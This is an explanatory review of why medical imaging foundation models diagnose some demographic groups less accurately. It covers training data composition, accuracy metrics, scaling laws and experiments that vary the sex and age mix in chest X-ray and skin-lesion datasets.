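# Unequal diagnostic accuracy across demographic groups in medical foundation models, and the part played by imbalanced training data

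## Medical foundation models, their training data and the measures of accuracy

A medical foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on a very large collection of medical images and then adapt to many diagnostic tasks. Earlier diagnostic software needed a separate model for nearly every disease, each trained on thousands of labelled images. A foundation model learns mostly from images without disease labels, so a hospital can add a new diagnosis with few or no labelled examples. Such models exist for chest X-rays, CT scans, images of the retina, skin images and microscope slides of tissue, and on some standard tests they match radiologists.

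Some medical foundation models miss disease more often in women, Black patients, particular age groups or people with dark skin. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026), a review of 87 records on diagnostic AI in general, reports published gaps by sex, age and race in the share of sick patients that models detected. These gaps ranged from 6 to 28 percentage points on two large American collections of chest X-rays.

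The usual explanation for unequal diagnostic accuracy is imbalanced training data, with groups that supply few images getting worse diagnoses. When Alluhaibi counted the sources of bias named in the literature, data representation came first with 38% of the mentions, ahead of algorithmic design (21%) and labelling (19%). The count measures how often researchers named each source, not how much each contributes to a gap in accuracy. The data representation category also combines sampling, disease prevalence and demographic coverage, which can act separately and probably need different remedies.

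Few of these models have become clinical products. As of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared only one radiology product built on a foundation model, Aidoc's CARE1, according to a review cited in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. Most of the evidence on unequal accuracy therefore concerns research models and public image archives.

### From pre-training to a diagnosis

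The core of the model is its encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called the image's features, or its representation. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2026) describes RayDINO, a chest X-ray encoder with 307 million parameters that reduces each image to 1,024 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what each number should represent. The encoder learns to compute them during pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, which usually involves no disease labels.

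Developers can pre-train a network on images alone by setting it a task whose answer is already in the image. *Foundation models for radiology* (De Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025) describes the common tasks. In masked modelling, software blanks out patches of a scan and the network predicts what was there. In contrastive learning, software rotates an image or adds noise to it, and the network learns to produce similar features for both versions. RayDINO's developers pre-trained it on 840,000 images alone, partly because they were concerned that local guidelines shape how radiologists write reports, and that training on those reports can make a model less reliable in a new population.

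The other way uses images together with text. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) describes CheXzero, a model trained on 377,110 chest X-rays, each paired with its radiology report. One encoder processes the image and another the text. Training moves the features of an X-ray towards those of its own report and away from those of other reports, so the reports take the place of labels.

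A model of this kind can make a zero-shot diagnosis, that is, one without labelled training examples. The user writes two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". The model computes how similar the image's features are to those of each sentence, and converts the two similarities *s*₁ and *s*₀ into a score:

*p* = exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₀))

The score approaches 1 when the image lies much closer to the sentence that affirms the disease than to the one that denies it. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* uses the same pairing of positive and negative sentences for CT-CLIP, a model for three-dimensional chest CT scans.

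An encoder that has never processed text needs labelled examples. The method that takes the least computation is a linear probe, in which the developer leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its features. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder itself. *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) compared these methods on the same chest models. For RAD-DINO, an image-only encoder, the probe had about 3,800 adjustable numbers. Partial fine-tuning, which also adjusts the encoder's last block, had 7.1 million, and full fine-tuning had all 86.6 million. Adjusting more numbers does not always improve performance much. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear probe on its skin model, PanDerm, did about as well as full fine-tuning.

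"Training data" can therefore mean either the pre-training data or the fine-tuning data. A group might supply 5% of the pre-training images and 30% of the labelled images that a hospital later uses for fine-tuning, so that group's "share of the training data" is ambiguous unless the collection is specified.

The table lists some current models and older ones still in use. The figures for eye models come from *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026) and *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026). The figures for tissue models come from *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*, and those for the skin model MONET come from *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*.

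| Model | Type of image | Pre-training data | Text in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayDINO | Chest X-rays | 840,000 images from the US and Spain | None |
| CheXzero | Chest X-rays | 377,110 images from one Boston hospital | Radiology reports |
| RETFound | Retina | 904,170 photographs; a separate version has 736,442 cross-sectional (OCT) scans | None |
| FLAIR | Retina | 288,307 public photographs | Descriptions of eye conditions |
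| PanDerm | Skin | About 2.1 million images from 11 institutions | None directly; an earlier image-text model guides training |
| MONET | Skin | 105,550 image-text pairs | Text from PubMed and textbooks |
| Virchow2 | Tissue slides | Over 3.1 million slides from 225,401 patients | None |

The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its demographic makeup. Two million images from 11 institutions can still include very few patients from one demographic group, and for many medical images nobody can check the patient's group because the files contain no demographic information.

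### Who is in the public chest datasets

Chest X-rays are a partial exception. Much of the research uses five public archives, and *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts the images in each by sex, race and age. Percentages are shares of each archive's images, and the table omits the two age bands between 40 and 80.

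| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Boston | Stanford | Bethesda | Alicante | Hanoi |
| Images | 357,167 | 223,458 | 112,120 | 160,736 | 5,323 |
| Patients | 61,927 | 64,925 | 30,805 | 67,590 | 5,323 |
| Female | 170,698 (47.8%) | 90,833 (40.6%) | 48,780 (43.5%) | 79,880 (49.7%) | 2,227 (41.8%) |
| White | 218,037 (61.0%) | 125,990 (56.4%) | No data | No data | No data |
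| Black | 55,611 (15.6%) | 11,999 (5.4%) | No data | No data | No data |
| Asian | 11,121 (3.1%) | 23,384 (10.5%) | No data | No data | No data |
| Other race | 72,398 (20.3%) | 62,085 (27.8%) | No data | No data | No data |
| Age 0–18 | 0 | 103 (0.05%) | 5,402 (4.8%) | 5,529 (3.4%) | 1,298 (24.4%) |
| Age 18–40 | 49,353 (13.8%) | 30,808 (13.8%) | 31,037 (27.7%) | 14,033 (8.7%) | 874 (16.4%) |
| Age over 80 | 53,935 (15.1%) | 35,924 (16.1%) | 1,019 (0.9%) | 37,562 (23.4%) | 260 (4.9%) |

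Some of the imbalances are large. Black patients account for about 5% of the images in CheXpert, and patients over 80 for less than 1% in the NIH archive. Women are a minority in all five archives, though only barely in PadChest. Three of the five do not record race. RayDINO was pre-trained on data from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest, so the overall racial make-up of its training data is unknown. In the two archives that do record race, Black patients account for 11.6% of the images.

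Patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 make up nearly equal shares of MIMIC-CXR, yet Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero, which was trained on that archive, misclassified sick patients as healthy more often in the younger group. This is a reason for caution about the usual explanation that imbalanced training data causes unequal accuracy.

These are counts of images, so a patient who comes back often is counted many times. MIMIC-CXR has almost six images per patient and PadChest fewer than two and a half. Yang and colleagues also dropped every image with incomplete demographic data, which matters most for VinDr-CXR. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2022) released 18,000 images in *VinDr-CXR*, and fewer than a third remain in the table. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues also reported filtering out children, but the youngest age band contains 1,298 images. Either the filter let many children through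 or the age field is often wrong. The count of 5,323 patients is also doubtful, because the dataset contains no patient identifiers, according to *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*.

The archives also differ in how their images were labelled, as *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes. The NIH used software to extract disease keywords from the written reports, and later work found the results noisy. The CheXpert team's software also had an "uncertain" label for hedged wording. Radiologists labelled about 27% of PadChest by hand. For VinDr-CXR, 17 radiologists shared the reading, with three independently labelling each training image and five agreeing on the labels of each test image.

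### Four things called imbalance

Writers on this subject use "imbalanced data" for at least four conditions. One group may supply fewer images than another, as Black patients do in CheXpert. A larger fraction of one group's images may show the disease, so that a model can improve its training score by treating signs of group membership as signs of illness. The training labels may be wrong more often for one group, for instance because doctors missed the disease in those patients. Finally, one group's scans may be taken more often on a particular machine, at a particular hospital or in a particular body position.

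Correcting one of these conditions does not correct the others. For example, drawing the same number of images from each group does not change the disease rates, the label errors or the scanners. The conditions also tend to occur together. Yang and colleagues found significant differences between the groups in MIMIC-CXR, both in disease rates and in the features that the encoder produced. De Almeida and colleagues cite separate studies in which a change in patient positioning, or in disease prevalence, was enough to lower a model's performance.

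### Measures of accuracy

An accuracy gap between groups can appear on one measure and not on another. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B for one disease, and 100 people in each group have it. The model gives only three different scores, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8: sick / healthy | 80 / 20 | 50 / 5 | 130 / 25 |
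| Score 0.2: sick / healthy | 12 / 48 | 42 / 63 | 54 / 111 |
| Score 0.01: sick / healthy | 8 / 832 | 8 / 832 | 16 / 1,664 |
| Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 96.0% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| Sensitivity at threshold 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| False positive rate at threshold 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity at threshold 0.1 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| False positive rate at threshold 0.1 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

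The decision threshold is the lowest score at which the model calls an image positive. At a threshold of 0.5, only people with a score of 0.8 count as positive. The model classifies 95.3% of the 2,000 people correctly, and its accuracy differs by only 1.5 percentage points between the two groups. The overall accuracy looks high partly because most people are healthy, and a program that called everybody healthy would reach 90%.

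Sensitivity is the fraction of sick people whom the model classifies as positive. It is 80% in group A and 50% in group B, so the model misses 20 of the 100 sick people in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of healthy people whom the model classifies as positive, which is 20 of 900 in group A and 5 of 900 in group B. Group B has fewer false positives but more missed cases, which suggests that the model tends to give people in group B lower scores.

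AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random sick person scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Group A has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy person. By this count, the sick person scores higher in 84,800 of them, so the AUROC is 0.942. For Group B it is 0.939. Comparing the groups by AUROC alone would show almost no gap.

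Calibration means that scores match observed frequencies. Of the 60 people in group A with a score of 0.2, 12 are sick, or 20%, which matches the score. Of the 105 people in group B with the same score, 42 are sick, or 40%, which is twice the risk in group A.

In this example, lowering the threshold to 0.1 closes the gap by bringing sensitivity to 92% in both groups, but it also causes more false alarms and reduces overall accuracy to 92.4%. A developer who tuned the threshold for accuracy would therefore choose the higher one, which misses half of the disease in group B. Yang and colleagues instead chose the threshold that maximises Youden's *J* (sensitivity minus FPR), which would be 0.1 here. Setting the threshold requires some labelled images, even for a zero-shot model.

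Changing the decision threshold cannot close other gaps. If the model's scores for sick and healthy patients overlap more in one group, its AUROC is lower, and a lower threshold can raise its sensitivity only by producing more false alarms than in the other group. When the disease is more common in one group, it is also mathematically impossible in general for a model to be calibrated in both groups and have equal error rates in both, as Alluhaibi notes, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters.

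The "no finding" label in many chest X-ray datasets causes confusion because it is positive when the image looks normal. A false positive for this label is a sick person classified as healthy, so researchers who study underdiagnosis report the FPR for "no finding" and the false negative rate (one minus sensitivity) for diseases.

### What race, sex, age and skin type mean in the records

A performance gap also depends on how patients are assigned to groups. Race in these archives is an entry in a hospital record. Yang and colleagues say that their demographic data are mainly what patients reported or physicians recorded, and that age, socioeconomic status and cultural assimilation can influence the answer. The entry does not measure ancestry or skin colour, although *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* recounts that networks can recover self-reported race from images in which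 no human expert can see it. The categories are also coarse, and more than a quarter of the CheXpert images fall under "other", which may combine people with little in common.

The sex field has two values, and Yang and colleagues called it "gender" in their prompts to the model. Age can be missing or doubtful, as the VinDr-CXR figures show, even though it looks like the most objective entry.

Studies of skin disease mostly use the Fitzpatrick type, a scale from I to VI that sorts people by how their skin burns and tans in the sun. Alluhaibi stresses that it was never meant as a general scale of skin tone, and cites comparisons that question its validity and repeatability. Fitzpatrick type and race are different variables, so the accuracy gap between skin types is a poor guide to the size of the gap between races. Random errors in demographic labels mix the groups together, which tends to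 make a real gap look smaller.

### How much of a gap comes from the data

The benchmark by Inácio and colleagues shows why the causes of unequal accuracy are hard to separate. They adapted six foundation models and two conventional networks to adult X-rays from VinDr-CXR, then tested them on PediCXR, a Vietnamese collection of children's X-rays. Every model's AUROC was at least 10 points lower on the children's X-rays. RAD-DINO with a linear probe fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

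The adaptation data were meant to contain no children, which could explain the loss in accuracy on children, but the children's images also come from another dataset, perhaps with different equipment and a different mix of diseases. The labelling rules differed too. An adult training image counted as diseased if any one of three radiologists reported the disease, while a single radiologist labelled each child's image. Inácio and colleagues therefore warn that they cannot isolate the effect of age. The size of the loss also depended on the method of adaptation, even when the children's share of the adaptation data stayed the same. BioViL-T, a chest model pre-trained on images and reports, reached an AUROC of only 0.39 on children with a linear probe, which is worse than chance, and 0.68 after full fine-tuning on the same adult images.

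Estimates of how much of an accuracy gap comes from the make-up of the training data can define that make-up narrowly or broadly. The narrow definition covers only the number of images from each group, so the effect to measure is how far the gap would move if a developer changed one group's share of the images and left everything else the same. The broad definition also includes disease rates, labels and imaging conditions, which extra images from the smaller group may not correct, however many are added.

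## How a group's share of the training images affects its error

The narrow definition is the easier one to test, because researchers can change one group's share of the images and keep everything else fixed. There is also a simple reason to expect an effect. During training, software adjusts the network to reduce its average loss, where the loss on an image measures how far the model's score is from the correct label. Every image counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size. If one group has a training share of α and an average loss of *L*₁, and everybody else has an average loss of *L*₂, the software minimises

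*L* = α*L*₁ + (1 − α)*L*₂

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) likewise express a population's overall error as the average of its groups' errors, weighted by each group's share of the population.

Suppose a group supplies 5% of the training images, about the share of Black patients in CheXpert. An adjustment to the model that reduces the loss on this group's images by 0.20 reduces the average loss by 0.01. If the same adjustment raises the loss on all other images by 0.011, the average rises slightly and training moves the model away from that adjustment, even though the loss on the small group's images falls about 18 times as much as the loss on the others rises.

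A small share of the training images can increase a group's error because the model has too few examples to learn from. Some of what a model has to learn is the same for all patients, and some is particular to the group. Rolf and colleagues analyze a linear model in which the features have the same effect in every group but each group has its own baseline. Data from all groups help to estimate the shared effects, while only the group's own data help to estimate its baseline. With *m* examples from the group, uncertainty about the baseline adds 1/*m* of the noise variance to the group's expected error, which is 10% of that variance with ten examples and 0.1% with a thousand.

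A small share can also raise a group's error when one rule has to serve groups that need different ones. In an invented example, a model uses a single cut-off for the width of the heart relative to the chest, but the ideal cut-off is 0.50 for the majority and 0.60 for the minority. If the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, the best single cut-off is the average of the two, weighted by share. At a minority share of 5%, it is 0.505, which is off by 0.005 for the majority and 0.095 for the minority. At equal shares, it is 0.55, which is off by 0.05 for both.

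Training on ten times as many images in the same proportions would reduce the baseline error to a tenth but leave the cut-off at 0.505. A flexible network can avoid the compromise by learning a different rule for each group, if the image shows which group the patient belongs to. A linear probe, with a few thousand adjustable parameters, is less able to do this.

### A formula for the error of each group

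Rolf and colleagues propose a scaling law, a formula that relates the error in one group to the amount of data. With *m* training images from the group and *n* images in total, it is

error ≈ σ²/*m*^*p* + τ²/*n*^*q* + δ

The term with σ² falls as the group's own sample grows. It is large when the model needs a lot of information that only this group's images contain. The term with τ² falls as the total sample grows, whichever groups the images come from. The floor δ is the error that remains with unlimited data, for instance because the disease is hard to see in these patients or because the test labels are wrong. The exponents *p* and *q* set how fast the two terms shrink. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other patients' images cannot help and τ is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the diagnosis, σ is zero. The formula applies only above some minimum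 group size, so it cannot predict the error for a group with no training images. It also has no separate term for compromise, which depends on the ratio of *m* to *n* and probably ends up in σ² when researchers fit the formula to data.

The table shows the formula's results for 100,000 training images, with *p* = *q* = 0.5, τ² = 4 and a floor of 5%. These values are all invented. The three middle columns are in percentage points.

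| Group-specific term | Images from the group | Own sample | Total sample | Floor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (σ² = 4) | 1,000 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 18.9% |
| Large (σ² = 4) | 50,000 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 8.1% |
| Small (σ² = 0.1) | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 6.6% |
| Small (σ² = 0.1) | 50,000 | 0.04 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 6.3% |

Raising a group's share of the images from 1% to 50% more than halves its error when the group-specific term is large, but makes almost no difference when that term is small. The share alone is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a group is losing. Most of the gain also comes early. With σ² = 4, increasing a group from 1,000 to 10,000 images lowers its error to 10.3%, which achieves about four-fifths of the improvement available from going to 50,000. If two groups have different error floors, say 5% and 9%, their errors will still differ by four percentage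 points when their shares are equal and everything else about them is the same.

The formula implies that minimising the error over the whole population can require giving a small group more than its population share of the training images, even though the group contributes little to that error. When *p* is the same for all groups, the best mix gives each group a share proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(*p*+1)), where γ is its share of the population. For a minority of 10% with the same σ² as the majority and *p* = 0.5, that share is about 19% of the training images. The first images from a small group reduce its error so steeply that they lower the overall average more than further images of the majority would.

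Estimates of these terms are unreliable. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a conventional network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, with 1 − AUROC as the error, and let the exponents differ between groups. The total-sample term was about zero for patients aged 55 and over but substantial for younger patients. Taken literally, this means that images of younger patients did not reduce the error for older patients, while images of older patients did reduce it for younger ones. But the standard deviation on the older group's τ was about 19,000 for an estimate near zero, and they caution against reading the fitted values literally. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found similar uncertainty when they repeated the procedure on chest X-rays grouped by sex, with some standard deviations several times larger than the estimates.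 The formula is useful for thinking about why shares matter in some cases and not in others, but it is not yet a reliable way to calculate how much a particular group would gain.

### Experiments that vary the mix of patients

Studies that compare group size with an existing model's accuracy have found contradictory results. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two chest encoders did about 3% worse for non-White patients and 5% worse in the two youngest age groups, which were also the smallest. It attributes the racial difference to sample size. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for models that write text about chest X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, the models almost always did best for Black patients, who supplied less than half as many samples as White patients. On PadChest, they never did best for patients over 65, the largest age group. Neither comparison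 isolates the effect of a group's share of the data, because the groups also differ in disease, labels and equipment. The same chest encoders did 6% worse on images from one scanner manufacturer than on those from another, a larger difference than the racial one.

To isolate the effect of a group's share, an experiment needs training sets that differ only in their mix of groups. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this early on with the NIH and CheXpert archives, in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women, and tested each network separately on men and women. They gave the male and female sets the same number of images of each disease, so that differences in disease rates could not explain the result, and repeated the experiment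 with 20 random splits of the data. The main results are for DenseNet-121, a conventional convolutional network trained to detect 14 chest diseases in the NIH images. Results were similar for two other architectures, ResNet and Inception-v3, and for the CheXpert images.

Larrazabal and colleagues found that networks trained only on men had a lower AUROC on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even with a 25/75 split, the average AUROC across diseases was significantly lower for the minority sex than with a balanced set. However, they found no significant difference between a balanced set and one made up entirely of the test patients' own sex. These results would fit the scaling law if the own-sample term had flattened out by a share of 50% but was still falling at 25%.

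This is good evidence that a group's share of the training images can affect its error, at least in conventional networks. All three architectures are of that type, and the DenseNet started from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so the only X-rays it trained on were those in the experiment. A foundation model has usually trained on many X-rays of both sexes before anyone fine-tunes it.

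Results for skin images are less consistent. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, used dermoscopic images (magnified photographs taken with a special lens) from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). They kept one lesion per patient, which left 35,884, and used linear programming to select sets with exact proportions of sex, age and diagnosis. Half of the lesions in every set were malignant. Women supplied 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and the test set was always balanced. For each mix, they trained a ResNet-50, another conventional network, with five random seeds.

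The network did better on men when men supplied 75% or more of the training images. Men and women had about the same AUROC when women supplied 50%, 75% or even 95%, and the network did better on women only when the training set contained no men. Women therefore needed more than 25% of the images to match the other group, while men needed at most 5%. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the network relies on cues specific to men, such as body hair, but they did not test this. In the scaling law, the group-specific term would be larger for women than for men.

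In their age experiment, they divided patients into five bands, from 50 and under to over 80, and trained on three mixes: mostly younger patients, 20% from each band, and mostly older patients. AUROC was highest in the youngest band and lowest in the oldest with all three mixes. They conclude that sex gaps come mainly from the training mix and age gaps from something else, perhaps wrinkles and pigment changes that obscure the signs of cancer in older skin.

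The three training sets differed in size, which weakens the conclusion about age. The younger-skewed set had 4,740 images, the balanced one 4,120 and the older-skewed one 2,348. Patients over 80 supplied 5%, 20% and 35% of these, or about 237, 824 and 822 images. The older-skewed set therefore had about as many images from the oldest patients as the balanced set, but 43% fewer images overall. The experiment shows that equal shares did not produce equal accuracy, but it provides little evidence about how more images from the oldest patients would have affected accuracy.

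Raumanns and colleagues chose not to run significance tests because they had only five runs per mix. When they tested the networks on two outside collections, accuracy dropped. The dependence on the sex mix was weaker on smartphone photographs from Brazil, and the gaps between men and women were smaller on a second set of dermoscopic images. They also discuss an earlier evaluation of a commercial skin cancer network, which showed no significant difference between the sexes although it was trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men. They suggest that the larger training set made up for the imbalance. This fits the scaling law, since a group with a small share of a very large dataset can still have plenty of images.

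### Cases where more images of women did not help

A group's share of the training images can affect its error without explaining the performance gap between groups. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, reused the two archives from Larrazabal and colleagues' study but sampled them differently. They took one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where possible, because some patients in the NIH archive have up to 184 images and a few people could strongly influence both training and testing. For each disease, they trained ResNet-50 models on equally sized training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women, and repeated this over ten splits.

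For most combinations of disease and archive, the network did better on the same sex at every mix of men and women in the training images. The training share therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the network would then have done better on men after training on men and better on women after training on women. In the NIH archive, it detected pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) better in men at every mix, including when it had trained only on women. In CheXpert, it detected pneumothorax better in women at every mix.

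Anatomy does not easily explain the reversal, since it is presumably much the same in NIH and Stanford patients. Weng and colleagues tested one anatomical explanation, that breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray, by cropping the lower two-fifths from every image. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap stayed. They also trained networks to detect pneumothorax on equal numbers of men and women from one archive and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever archive had supplied the training images. This suggests that the gap comes from the NIH test images or their labels, in which case changing the training mix could not remove it.

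Weng and colleagues still found that the mix of men and women in the training images affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases, so their results do not contradict those of Larrazabal and colleagues on that point. The two experiments also handled disease rates differently, which could matter. Larrazabal and colleagues made disease counts equal in men and women, while Weng and colleagues kept the differing rates found in the archives.

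A model can do better on one group when it is trained on another. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, found this in software that outlines organs in abdominal CT scans, a different task from diagnosis that raises the same question about training data. In each of two public datasets, AMOS and TotalSegmentator, they trained one model on men only and another on women only, with equally many scans, and tested both models on both sexes. For women's left kidneys in AMOS, the model trained on men produced outlines that overlapped with the correct ones 1.25% more than those of the model trained on women, and a measure of the largest errors along the outline was about a quarter as large. In both datasets, the left kidneys of patients under 50 were also outlined more accurately when the training scans came from patients over 70.

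Čevora and colleagues think that variety in the training images matters more than the patients' demographic labels. In TotalSegmentator, men's kidney volumes had a standard deviation of 80 ml, against 69 ml for women's, so a model trained on men learns from a wider range of kidneys. More variation in organ volume tended to go with better outlines, but this correlation comes from a handful of training sets and was much clearer in TotalSegmentator than in AMOS. The difference in variety would also explain why training only on women reduced the overlap score for men's kidneys in TotalSegmentator by about 6%, while training only on men caused no comparable loss for women's kidneys.

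It is unclear from these results why a model sometimes has to be trained on a group's own images to diagnose that group accurately, but in other cases does just as well, or slightly better, when trained on images from other groups.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on a group's share of the training images for many groups, then looked for a property that predicts the strength of this dependence. They trained a base model on a random sample of a dataset and fine-tuned it on 11 further sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. For each group, they plotted balanced accuracy (the mean of the sensitivity and the fraction of healthy patients classified correctly) against this share and fitted a straight line. The slope is the gain in accuracy when a group's share rises from 0%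 to 100%, and they averaged it over the two groups that an attribute defines.

The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, so some groups gained nothing from their own images and others gained up to 14 percentage points. The table gives some of the slopes for two medical tasks: detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in MIMIC-CXR, and telling malignant from benign lesions in HAM10000, a collection of dermoscopic images. One version of the experiment updated only the last layer of the network, as in a linear probe, and the other updated the whole network.

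| Task and attribute | Slope, last layer only | Slope, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Chest: frontal or side view | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Chest: portable or fixed scanner | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Chest: under or over 60 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Chest: sex | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Chest: White or non-White | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Chest: random split | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Skin: source of the images | 0.020 | 0.129 |
| Skin: place on the body | 0.010 | 0.082 |
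| Skin: sex | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| Skin: under or over 50 | −0.011 | 0.049 |
| Skin: random split | −0.001 | −0.010 |

The random splits, in which the two groups differ only by chance, show how large a slope can be by accident. In the chest data, the slopes for race and sex were barely distinguishable from those for a random split. In the skin data, sex made a difference of nearly six points when all of the network's weights could be trained, which agrees with what Raumanns and colleagues found.

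The tiny slope for sex in the chest data seems to conflict with the findings of Larrazabal and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Alloula and colleagues started with a model already trained on about 33,000 chest X-rays of both sexes, while the networks of Larrazabal and colleagues had no such prior training. When Alloula and colleagues trained from scratch, a group's share affected the loss about ten times as much as it did with last-layer fine-tuning. They also studied only one disease, and Weng and colleagues had found large differences between diseases.

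Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some groups depend more than others on their own images, and none reliably predicted the slopes. The explanations were that the group had been rare in the base model's training data, that the base model had performed badly on it, and that few of its images showed the disease. A group's share of the base model's training data did not correlate significantly with its dependence in any of the three real datasets (chest X-rays, skin images and online comments). The base model's accuracy on a group did correlate with its dependence for chest X-rays and comments, but not for skin images.

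Alloula and colleagues' explanation, which they call the latent separation hypothesis, is that the further apart a model's encoder places the features of two groups with the same diagnosis, the more each group's accuracy depends on its share of the fine-tuning data. If men and women with the same diagnosis have the same distribution of features, a classifier fitted to men will also work for women. If the distributions lie far apart, the classifier needs examples from both groups.

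They measure the distance by total variation. For two distributions, this is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one region of the feature space. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose that it is at most ε, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. Now fine-tune the last layer twice, on two sets that differ only in their mix of groups. Let *A*′ and *A*″ be the overall balanced accuracies of the two resulting models, and *A*′(*g*) and *A*″(*g*) their accuracies in group *g*. Alloula and colleagues prove that

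|*A*′(*g*) − *A*″(*g*)| ≤ 2ε + |*A*′ − *A*″|

The proof uses the fact that a last layer divides the feature space into a positive region and a negative region. The sensitivity in a group is the fraction of its sick patients who fall in the positive region. Since the groups' distributions differ by at most ε on any region, this fraction is within ε of the overall sensitivity. The same argument applies to healthy patients and the negative region, so each model's accuracy in the group is within ε of its overall accuracy. The difference between two models' accuracies in the group is therefore within 2ε of the difference between their overall accuracies. With ε = 0.02 and overall accuracies that differ by 0.002, changing the training mix can move the group's accuracy by at most 4.2 points.

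The theorem guarantees that the mix hardly matters when the separation is small, but it does not guarantee that the mix matters when the separation is large. Its limits are also loose in practice. Alloula and colleagues calculated limits of mostly 0 to 0.25, and above 0.5 for the skin data, where the actual slopes were much smaller. Their estimate of the distance compares one feature at a time and averages the results. Two groups can look similar on each feature and still be easy to tell apart when a classifier combines the features, so the estimate can be well below the ε that the theorem requires. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore has to come from experiments.

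The clearest demonstration uses a small network that Alloula and colleagues trained to classify handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as even or odd. They grouped the digits in two ways, by colour and by whether the digit was below five. Colour is irrelevant to the answer, so the network does not need to represent red and green digits differently. The value of the digit does matter, because a network cannot learn that 8 is even from images of 2 and 4. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between colours, which was close to that between random groups. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply as their share of the training images fell, while accuracy on red or green digits hardly changed. All the groups had equal shares of the original training data, equal initial accuracy and equal numbers of even digits, so the three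 common explanations would have predicted no difference.

In the three real datasets, distance was also strongly correlated with how much a group's error depended on its share of the training images, and this held with two other measures of distance. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the whole network could change or when training started from scratch.

To test whether separation causes the dependence, Alloula and colleagues trained a chest model with a penalty for placing frontal and side views far apart among patients with the same diagnosis. The penalty reduced the measured separation by about 13%, and the average slope over five attributes fell from 0.010 to zero, as the hypothesis predicts. But the model's overall accuracy also fell, from 0.794 to 0.737, and a model with that large a loss may have lost the ability to use any group's particular features. The original slope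 was also small, at only one percentage point. Alloula and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Fine-tuning foundation models on different mixes

The most relevant test for foundation models uses CheXagent, whose encoder learned from images and text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, whose encoder learned from images alone. Each was pre-trained on more than a million images. Alloula and colleagues used both encoders to compute features for MIMIC-CXR images, measured the distances between groups, and trained a single classification layer on sets of 16,000 images, varying the mix of groups in each set.

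In both models, groups defined by attributes of the image were furthest apart, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and sex. The makeup of the fine-tuning data affected accuracy in the same order. The correlation between the distance separating groups and how much their accuracy depended on their share of the data was between 0.60 and 0.95. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by view or by procedure (portable or fixed scanner) raised mean accuracy in the affected groups by two to three percentage points. A method that also adjusts a small part of the encoder gave similar results with CheXagent.

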